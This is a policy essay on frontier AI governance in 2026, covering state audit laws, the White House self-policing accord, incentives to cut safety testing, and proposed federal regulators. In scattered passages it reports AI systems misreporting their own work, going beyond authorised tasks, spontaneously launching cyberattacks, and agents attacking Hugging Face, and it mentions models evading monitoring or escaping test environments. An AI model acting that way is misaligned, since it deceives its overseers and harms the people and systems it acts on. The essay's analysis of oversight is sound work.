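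California has added two laws on AI auditing in general. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent auditors to assess whether AI systems and models comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors and sets standards for their independence (CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Illinois will need auditors for frontier developers from 2028, a year before California's chatbot audits begin. Steady demand for child-safety audits could give firms a reason to hire and train people who might later audit frontier developers too.

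Child-safety auditors and frontier auditors need only some of the same skills. Both need to test a model's behaviour, examine a company's internal records and resist pressure from the client who pays them. But child-safety auditors also need to understand adolescent psychology and interface design, while frontier auditors need to understand cyberattacks, biology, the protection of model weights and how to tell whether an agent can escape its test environment. A firm could therefore audit chatbots competently for years without learning how to audit frontier models.

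Efforts to protect minors from chatbots and to control frontier models already share many methods. In their December 2025 letter, the attorneys general asked companies to separate safety decisions from revenue decisions, let outsiders test models before release without fear of retaliation, log incidents publicly and withdraw products they could not fix. Campaigners want nearly all of this for frontier models. Officials who learn to enforce such duties on chatbots will have experience relevant to frontier models, even if they lack the technical knowledge.

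The opposing worry is that regulating chatbots takes attention and money away from frontier risks. Newsom signed 13 bills on children's online safety in a single day in September 2026 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). The attorney general, who enforces SB 53, must now also set up a public chatbot complaint system and read the audit summaries. After passing chatbot laws, legislators may also feel that they have dealt with AI.

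There is little evidence so far that chatbot laws and frontier laws have crowded each other out. California and New York, which along with Connecticut passed the strictest chatbot laws, were also the first states to pass frontier laws. The two kinds of law are more likely to compete for staff than for votes, because training two teams of AI specialists takes an attorney general's office much longer than passing two bills takes a legislature. Governors could reduce the problem by funding both teams. California's own analysts warned that even the cheaper chatbot bill needed new money.

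The October suits against OpenAI combine child protection with controls on frontier models before the expertise to apply those controls exists. The complaints are mainly about harm to children and other users, but they also cite AI cybersecurity incidents. Among other things, the states want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values (Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026)). That would restrict frontier development more tightly than any law an American legislature has passed. State judges, including one in Mason County, West Virginia, would have to decide whether a model met the condition, although researchers have no agreed test for it.

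## The White House accord and the commercial pressure on self-policing

President Trump chose to rely on AI companies to police themselves two weeks before eight states sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. On 29 September 2026 he invited nearly two dozen technology executives to lunch at the White House, where the leaders of six companies signed a one-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. The signatories were Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Trump also signed and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

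### Four layers of control and no penalties

Each company promised four layers of control. It will monitor its models during training and use for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats, and make sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team will check that the monitoring works and fix any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls. An independent committee of the board will oversee all three layers and receive the reports. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces most of the text.

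The promise covers models that are still in training, so it applies earlier than the tests AISI and CAISI usually run shortly before a release. If the companies take it seriously, it should also cover internal experiments like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

A company that breaks its promises under the accord faces no penalty. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* points out that the accord carries no legal weight, although Trump called it "morally binding". The government appoints no common auditor and sets no testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The auditors report to the company's own board, and the companies did not promise to publish the results. Some signatories already did much of what they agreed to, or had promised to do it. A briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces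 AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), notes that President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from similar companies in 2023.

Existing laws may still give the accord some force. A company that advertised an outside audit but never commissioned one could face a deception claim under consumer law. California also forbids large developers from violating their published safety frameworks, so a large developer that copied the four layers into its framework would have to follow them in that state.

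In October Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, which gives it until about the start of February 2027. On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed the first dates for the accord, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

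| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Present its plan and timetable for technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors, which checks whether the company is keeping to the accord |

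A company could meet all three December deadlines by appointing staff, signing a contract and publishing a plan. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a board committee could review compliance in January before any auditor had reported to it. Each company also sets its own minimum standards, so the six companies may adopt six different sets.

### The case for self-policing

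Supporters of self-policing point first to developers' expertise. Developers have the models, the test records and most of the people who understand them. Huang told CNBC that if AI safety is not an engineering problem, nobody can solve it. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has gone further and dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". He has a point that the tests are immature, particularly for agents, but companies' own evaluations rely on the same methods.

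Companies can also act quickly. The signatories plan to meet regularly and update their standards as models improve, which is much easier than amending a statute. If they keep to the December deadline, they will have hired auditors a year before Illinois's audit requirement begins.

Reputation should give companies a reason to do all this well. Huang said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A business will hesitate to give an AI agent access to its accounts if the agent's developer is known for losing control of its models. Zuckerberg said the accord should give people more confidence in what each company builds.

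The fourth argument concerns liability. Companies that cause harm can expect lawsuits like California's against OpenAI. The accord might make these suits easier to win, because an auditor's written warning would be good evidence that the company could have foreseen the harm. For the same reason, company lawyers may prefer auditors who put little in writing.

Musk described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework" and thought it better than each company grading only its own, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). The accord he signed is weaker than that, because the companies will write standards together but none of them gained a right to inspect another's models.

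All these arguments depend on a company being able to act on what it knows despite commercial pressure. Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told the Associated Press that the race between developers leads to unsafe decisions and that the public suffers the consequences. He wants strong liability and regulation instead of voluntary promises.

### Why two careful developers might both cut testing

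An example with invented figures shows how competition can have this effect. Two developers are about to release rival models. If they launch at the same time, each earns $10 billion. If one cuts testing and launches three months earlier, it earns $14 billion and the other earns $6 billion.

Cutting testing also makes a serious accident more likely. An accident would frighten customers and bring new restrictions, which would hurt both companies, whichever of them caused it. Suppose that each decision to cut testing costs each company $3 billion on average. Their earnings are then:

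| | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | A: $10 billion, B: $10 billion | A: $3 billion, B: $11 billion |
| **A cuts testing** | A: $11 billion, B: $3 billion | A: $4 billion, B: $4 billion |

If B tests fully, A earns $11 billion by cutting testing and $10 billion by testing fully. If B cuts testing, A earns $4 billion by cutting and $3 billion by testing fully. A therefore earns $1 billion more by cutting, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both cut testing and earn $4 billion each, when they would have earned $10 billion each if both had tested fully. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise even if neither company is reckless, and the table leaves out the harm an accident would do to everyone else.

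A developer would no longer choose to cut testing if the expected penalty exceeded $1 billion, whether it came from a fine or a damages claim. If a regulator caught only one offender in four, the penalty would have to exceed $4 billion. New York's $1 million maximum for a first violation is far too small. The European Union's maximum, $1.5 billion for a developer with $50 billion in revenue, would be enough only if regulators caught more than two offenders in three.

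Reputation could have the same effect without a regulator if customers could tell whether a company had tested a model properly and would pay it at least $1 billion more if it had. It may also help that developers release several models a year. If A cuts testing now, it gains $1 billion, but if B retaliates by cutting testing on the next model, A earns at most $4 billion on its own next model instead of $10 billion. Two companies that could see each other's testing might therefore keep it up for years without any law.

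However, developers mostly cannot see each other's testing. Published audits could change that, which is a good reason for the accord's auditors to report to more than a board committee. The threat of retaliation would also do little to deter a company that expected its next model to put it permanently ahead.

### Safety frameworks that depend on competitors

Anthropic's experience closely matches the example. In September 2023 the company publicly committed not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained that commitment, but in February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to pause.

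Anthropic blamed a "collective action problem". Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

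Anthropic now separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still promises to delay "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, but only in two situations. In one, Anthropic is clearly ahead and has not shown that it can contain the risk. In the other, it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can contain the risk, and its own protections are weaker than theirs.

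Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, the situation in the right-hand column of the table. In that situation, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause. It also admits that it will often not have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and that some concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. The research organisation GovAI also had a rather negative first reaction, but its assessment is more measured. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic did not lower any existing protection and that it added regular reports on the overall risk from its models.

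Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months. If it goes ahead with a model mainly because competitors pose similar risks, its board and a separate trust must approve that reasoning. But it has to commission an outside review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. The public therefore gets more information about the risks than before, but a weaker promise about what Anthropic will do.

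OpenAI had added a similar clause in April 2025. If a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires the company to first confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that the overall risk of severe harm will not rise meaningfully. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause when it appeared.

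The duty to announce an adjustment is valuable because it would at least inform competitors and the public. But OpenAI decides for itself whether the conditions are met. If several developers have such clauses, each could cite another's lower standard as a reason to lower its own. The clauses could also raise standards, as Anthropic intends with its promise to try to match any competitor's safeguard that works better and costs no more.

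State law may not stop these changes, because both companies address legal requirements in documents separate from their voluntary policies. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for California and the European Union and kept its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. California might have no case under SB 53 if a company broke a promise that appeared only in its voluntary policy.

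### A model that OpenAI held back

The day before the accord, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. In internal tests the model had been more deceptive than its predecessors. It sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

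This is the best evidence for self-policing so far. OpenAI gave up a product on the eve of its annual developer conference, apparently without pressure from any regulator, and faster than any of the public bodies could have decided. In the terms of the payoff example, it chose to test properly and accept the loss without knowing what its competitors would do.

However, the flaws also made GPT-6.1 Astra a worse product, since few businesses want an agent that misreports its own work. Self-policing would face a harder test if customers loved a model that was dangerous only to other people. OpenAI also had unusual reasons to be careful that week, because California had opened an investigation and the company was about to apologise to Australia for its handling of the Medicare breach.

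OpenAI has been less careful at other times. The same day, Britain's AISI published a study of GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market. AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) reports that, in simulations, the model spontaneously carried out cyberattacks significantly more often than two earlier OpenAI models. A day later, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into other systems.

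Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI a fair bit of credit but objects that a private company should not be the one to decide whether such a product reaches the public. The objection holds even if OpenAI decided correctly. If OpenAI had released the model, no American agency would have had a statute designed to stop it.

### Calls to slow down

In September Amodei pledged to slow the development of the most advanced AI, and Trump rebuked him on social media. Sam Altman of OpenAI also called for a slower pace. "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model", he told CNBC on the day of the accord. Many of their employees agreed. The OpenAI researcher Jasmine Wang wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*,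 she guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10% of all staff at frontier developers.

The petitioners appealed to the government because a company that slows down alone gives its competitors an advantage. People caught in a prisoner's dilemma would be expected to make this appeal, but a company that wanted to look responsible without changing anything could also make it, so what companies do matters more than what they ask for. OpenAI did hold back a model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in the same month as Amodei's pledge, but that doesn't settle whether the company is slowing down, because a slowdown in training would affect later models first.

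The companies could get into legal trouble if they agreed among themselves to slow down. Private plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing developers of coordinating to "pace" AI, and the law firm Crowell & Moring thinks the regular meetings planned under the accord may raise similar concerns. But a developer that slows down alone risks losing customers. Only the government can remove the legal risk of a joint slowdown, and on the day he signed the accord Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology.

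### What investors are buying

Commercial pressure will probably grow as the developers raise more money. Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its stock-market listing set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, more than twice the figure reported when the company filed in the spring. In the same document, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said OpenAI would delay its listing until it could make confident safety decisions. Basu writes that, at the same time, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

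A stock market listing could help or harm safety. Shareholders who have paid for rapid growth will not welcome a model being held back for three months, and the share price would fall within hours. But a listed company must tell investors about serious problems, and they can sue if it misleads them, so a listing may expose safety failures that a private company could have kept quiet. The warning in Anthropic's prospectus also protects the company, because an investor who has read that the technology might be catastrophic will find it hard to claim they were misled about the danger.

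Delaying its listing spares OpenAI daily judgement by stock market investors. But its private investors also expect a return on $30 billion, and they get it only if the company keeps selling better models.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October, two days after Brockman promised to work with outside auditors, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

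OpenAI says the three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI's research leaders said an internal investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in public. They also said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was about to sign contracts with outside safety assessors.

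According to a Wall Street Journal account in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI suspected the three of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with that person. The investigation began after a September press article about Astra's design, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

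The researchers deny wrongdoing and say they never received a written explanation. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He believes he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. In a letter to OpenAI's safety committee on 8 October, the three said they feared the dismissals would discourage colleagues from speaking up (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)).

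Nobody outside the company can tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its findings. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs, since a competitor could save a great deal of money by copying them. Disappearing messages look bad, but many people use them routinely, and their use does not show what the messages contained.

The dispute matters for oversight because a model's design can affect its safety. Today's leading models write out much of their reasoning, and researchers read it to detect misbehaviour. A new design might make models more capable while hiding that reasoning. An outside evaluator would then need to know about the design to judge the risk. Anthropic has set a limit similar to OpenAI's. In autumn 2026 it agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems, but excluded information about model architectures.

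The law offers employees in this position little protection. California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report a serious danger to officials or managers, but probably not someone who told METR the same thing, even though OpenAI had invited METR to investigate. After the dismissals, an employee whose job includes briefing the accord's new auditors may well consult a lawyer before doing so.

### Election money, lobbying and jobs

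The industry also tries to influence who writes the rules. Two rival networks of political committees spent at least $117 million on the 2026 midterm elections, nearly 12 times CAISI's annual appropriation. Developers or their leaders helped to fund both of them. The figures in this table come mainly from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
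|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Backers include | OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investor Marc Andreessen | Anthropic and Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided at the time | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

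Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) note in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that both networks largely stopped directly supporting candidates in most general elections. Leading the Future and an allied committee made an exception for the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, spending $4.8 million on her campaign. She lost, although Trump had won the state by 18 points.

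The AI and crypto industries spent most of their money in close races on the losing side. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races with a result by the morning after the election, and the candidates favoured by the two industries' committees had lost nine of them. The committees had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of these races and $28.3 million on the winning side. But the largest crypto committee alone spent $166 million over the whole campaign, so these results are better evidence about crypto than about AI.

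Leading the Future's clearest success came in June, when Alex Bores, who had written New York's RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. A state legislator elsewhere could reasonably conclude that writing a frontier AI law might end a career in national politics. But the victory also mobilised supporters of AI safety, and OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman cancelled a second donation of $25 million. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, won a House seat in November with Public First's help.

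Voters had also turned against the industry. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. Byron Donalds, the Republican who was elected governor of Florida, backed state AI regulation even though Leading the Future had spent more than $2 million supporting him. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than the industry's money.

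Money may still work better at stopping laws than at electing allies. A bill needs the House, 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, so an opponent needs to block only one of these. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out the 60-vote requirement after the election. A few dozen reluctant senators can keep federal policy as it is, whatever the new members want, and that policy is currently the accord.

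Election spending far exceeds known spending on lobbying. Leading the Future's spending against Bores alone was more than three times the $2.5 million that campaigners counted in six months of lobbying against California's 2025 proposals on children and AI. Direct access to officials may matter more than either. Amodei dined privately with Trump two days before signing the accord, and Trump said he would consult the industry before choosing someone to oversee it.

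Companies also hire people who know how to write the rules. Two contributors to the Carnegie report on California's disclosure law, for example, went to Anthropic and OpenAI. When an expert leaves a regulator for a company, the company gains someone who knows how officials think and where a rule is weak. Such moves are not corrupt, and the two contributors may well make their new employers more careful.

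The administration has further reduced the supply of independent experts. As Eastland explains, its officials long distrusted the organisations best suited to evaluate models, partly because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI down. If the government distrusts these organisations and the companies employ most other experts, few people remain who could audit a frontier model and satisfy everyone.

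### Whether developers want rules in order to shut out rivals

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suspects that the largest developers want regulation for their own benefit. "We can't let these large labs have regulatory capture", he told the House Financial Services Committee, because it would stop innovation (Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*). Regulatory capture usually means that a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. Bessent worries that a few companies will shape the rules to keep others out, and his remedy is to expand open models that anyone can use.

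His suspicion makes economic sense. A law that cost $5 million a year to comply with would take 0.01% of revenue from a developer with $50 billion, but 10% from a start-up with $50 million. Anthropic and OpenAI also need to stay ahead of cheaper competitors to justify valuations above a trillion dollars, so a rule that slowed those competitors would be worth far more to the two companies than it cost them.

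However, existing rules do not fit the theory very well. The heaviest duties in California, New York and Illinois fall only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Anthropic's own policy recommends third-party governance of all relevant frontier developers, but without unnecessary burdens on smaller ones. The largest companies also disagree about strict regulation. OpenAI's president gave $25 million to a network that fights it, and would have had little reason to do so if it were simply a good way to keep rivals out.

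In the payoff example, developers have a more innocent motive for wanting regulation, because each company would earn $10 billion instead of $4 billion if a law made both test fully. The law would work only if it also covered any newcomer able to build an equally powerful model, because otherwise the newcomer could skip the tests and launch first. A company that sincerely wants such a law will therefore ask the government to regulate some of its smaller competitors, just as a company trying to exclude them would.

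Their motives matter less than the details of what they ask for. A rule based on what a model can do affects a start-up only if it builds something dangerous, whereas a fixed licence fee or a long application process for every developer would hurt start-ups whatever they built. Legislators should be suspicious of any large company that proposes either. Bessent's alternative also has a weakness, because nobody can withdraw an open model after its release if it turns out to be dangerous.

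Bessent's charge is more convincing when applied to his own government's arrangements. When officials met the largest developers in August to settle the voluntary review scheme, Fortune reported that smaller developers were unhappy about rules they could not read. Under the accord, six companies will write safety standards together, and the text leaves open whether the government will later turn the accord's commitments into law. A start-up could then have to follow standards that its biggest competitors had designed around their own products. The companies could avoid much of this problem by publishing their drafts and taking comments from smaller developers and outside experts before adopting them.

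## Plans for an American frontier AI regulator

Under the White House accord, each company chooses its own auditor, and no public body can overrule the audit's result. Company leaders and members of Congress proposed several stronger arrangements in 2026. All would have outsiders test frontier models, but they differ on who should employ the testers and whether anyone should be able to stop a release.

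### A standards body modelled on FINRA

FINRA oversees American securities brokers. Firms that deal with the public must join it, follow its rules and pay its fees, and it can fine or expel those that break the rules. FINRA is a private organisation, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the industry funds FINRA but does not control its board, because public representatives must outnumber industry members.

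Hassabis wants a similar body for frontier AI. It would use benchmarks to decide whether a model was "frontier-class". The developer of such a model would hand it over up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous hacking and biological abilities, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Developers would help write the first tests, but the body would later build secret ones so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

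The review would be voluntary at first. Once passing became compulsory, the requirement would apply to every frontier model released in the United States, including foreign and open-weight models. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. But Hassabis ties the review to release, so it would not cover models that a company used only internally.

In July, the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, helped develop a similar proposal for a regulator that would report to the SEC. Eastland and Cook reported for Bloomberg that the plan was meant to satisfy both Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks and AI companies frustrated by the government's unpredictable interventions. Its sponsors had not decided what the regulator would test, who would pay for it or what exactly the SEC would do.

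The SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them, according to Fortune (2026). This is a reason to consider it for supervising tests for biological weapons, though it seems an odd choice for that job. Its authority comes from securities law, so Congress would probably have to pass a new statute before the SEC could make an AI developer join such an organisation.

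### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's blueprint *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) would have CAISI do the testing. Congress would first give CAISI a legal basis, more money, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough capacity, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release.

CAISI would test a model together with its safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not block the release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

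Private assessors certified by CAISI would also periodically examine how companies use highly capable models internally and how close the companies are to recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. OpenAI's plan would require incident reports only for deployed models. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face the following month ran on a model OpenAI never planned to release, so the plan, read literally, would not have required OpenAI to report the attack.

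The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, points out that the testing requirement is only as effective as CAISI's ability to keep up with every release. The rule on missed deadlines makes this a serious weakness, because if Congress underfunded CAISI, models would be released untested without any change to the law. The institute also notes that there are only about five frontier developers, so government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private assessment industry.

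### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The draft would have overridden state laws on how developers build AI models for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the provision. According to Saxena, these laws included a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its treatment of state law made it harmful on balance.

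The sponsors introduced the frontier safety rules as a separate bill on 23 July, having corrected an important flaw in the draft. The draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. A well-funded start-up with no sales could therefore have trained a frontier model without any duties under the rules.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, divides developers into three tiers:

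| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model, and report incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Also publish a safety framework and hire a yearly auditor |
| Very large | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Also hire a licensed independent verification organisation |

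According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, about five companies would be in the top tier. Their verifiers would judge whether a safety framework is good enough, whereas Illinois requires auditors but does not require them to make that judgment. To meet the standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier could therefore accept more risk from a model that might cure diseases, although there is no agreed way to measure either the benefits or the risk.

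Suppose that on 1 March a verifier reports that a company's internal model could evade monitoring. The company and the Commerce Department receive the report at the same time. The company has until 15 March to explain what it will do about the problem, and the verifier has another week to say whether that is enough. By 31 March the company must send its response to the department and publish a redacted version of the report, but it can keep using the model throughout this process.

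If the verifier finds an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage, it must alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, but must normally give the company a chance to fix the problem first. A longer order requires written findings and lasts 90 days, after which the Secretary can renew it only with new findings. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day.

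No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would also have to state the basis for every order, which Lutnick did not do when he wrote to Anthropic in June. However, a company could ask only the department to review the first order, and courts could hear only constitutional challenges until the Secretary issued a longer order. The June restriction lasted 18 days, so a similar order could end before a judge reviewed it.

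*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* identifies further gaps in the July text. The text provides no money, gives the new regulator no power to subpoena documents, and omits the whistleblower protections that were in the draft. The emergency powers cover every frontier developer, but the duty to raise the alarm falls only on verifiers, which only developers in the top tier have.

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, still considers the bill the most promising proposal so far. He likes that it licenses verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law, because verifiers can change their methods as models change. Trahan has since revised the bill so that stronger state laws would remain in force.

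### Approval before release, and evaluators inside companies

The MONITOR Act, introduced by the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would create a licensing system. Independent verification organisations would assess an advanced model, and its developer could release it only after a new regulator in the Commerce Department had approved it. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the government has to justify stopping a model.

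Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Schiff would probably describe it differently, as he called for federal oversight because he thinks the profit motive and a "collective action problem" make voluntary safeguards insufficient, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

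Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy announced the SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test a model before the company's staff could use it, and again before customers received it. The model would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block it if it seemed unacceptably dangerous.

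Such evaluators might have been at OpenAI in May, when its staff first noticed agents exchanging messages, but they would have helped only if they had understood the messages better than the staff did.

The SAFE AI Act also goes furthest in limiting the speed of development. CAISI could make companies set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them, and hold the companies to those limits. It could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against other people.

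Most of this would start 18 months after the bill became law, although the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. At the pace of progress the UN panel cited, the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete would grow 6- to 23-fold during those 18 months.

The dashes in this table mark points that Hashim and colleagues leave out of their comparison of the three bills.

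| | Hassabis's body | OpenAI's blueprint | FRONTIER Act (July text) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | CAISI, plus certified private assessors | Licensed private verifiers | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Who pays | Mostly the industry | Government, for CAISI's tests | Developers hire the verifiers | – | Government, as the evaluators' employer |
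| Who can block a release | The body, once its tests become compulsory | Nobody | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | A new regulator, which must approve each release | Commerce Secretary |
| Internal use covered | No | Only in periodic assessments | Yes | – | Yes |
| When powers begin | Voluntary at first, with no date for compulsory tests | Once CAISI has the capacity | Emergency orders at once, verification within a year of the first licence | – | Emergency orders almost at once, most rules after 18 months |
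| State law | Not addressed | Overridden on frontier safety | Overridden, but the revised bill keeps stronger laws | Stronger laws survive | Stronger laws survive |

### When companies pay their own auditors

Credit-rating agencies are the best-known example of what can go wrong when companies choose and pay their own evaluators. Before 2008, banks bundled thousands of mortgages into securities and sold shares in them. Many investors would buy only highly rated securities. The bank selling a security chose and paid the agency that rated it, so a strict agency risked losing business to a more generous one. This gave agencies a reason to be lenient even without bribes, and they gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed.

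The danger may be greater in frontier AI, because the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would have only about five potential clients. A verifier that offended one of them could lose a fifth of its market.

The July text contains some protection. Each verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry before it gets a licence. A company cannot suppress a report, because the government receives it at the same time as the company. A verifier loses its licence if a model it verified turns out to fall short of the standard, unless it had identified the problem, recommended an adequate remedy and been ignored. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether verifiers were still independent.

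But the bill would make verifiers almost immune from lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the verifier's wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. This may attract firms that could not otherwise get insurance, but it leaves the loss of a licence as nearly the only penalty a careless verifier would face.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress. It would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. As in Illinois, an evaluator would still have a reason to please a client that might hire it again. A regulator could solve more of the problem by assigning evaluators to developers and collecting the fees from the developers.

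Nguyen and colleagues would use only money from outside the industry to define what "safe" and "tested" mean, but would have companies pay for shared testing equipment. The three experts doubt that a public majority on the board is enough, because public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time. Government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act would not depend on a company's fees, but some might still hope for a much better-paid job at that company later.

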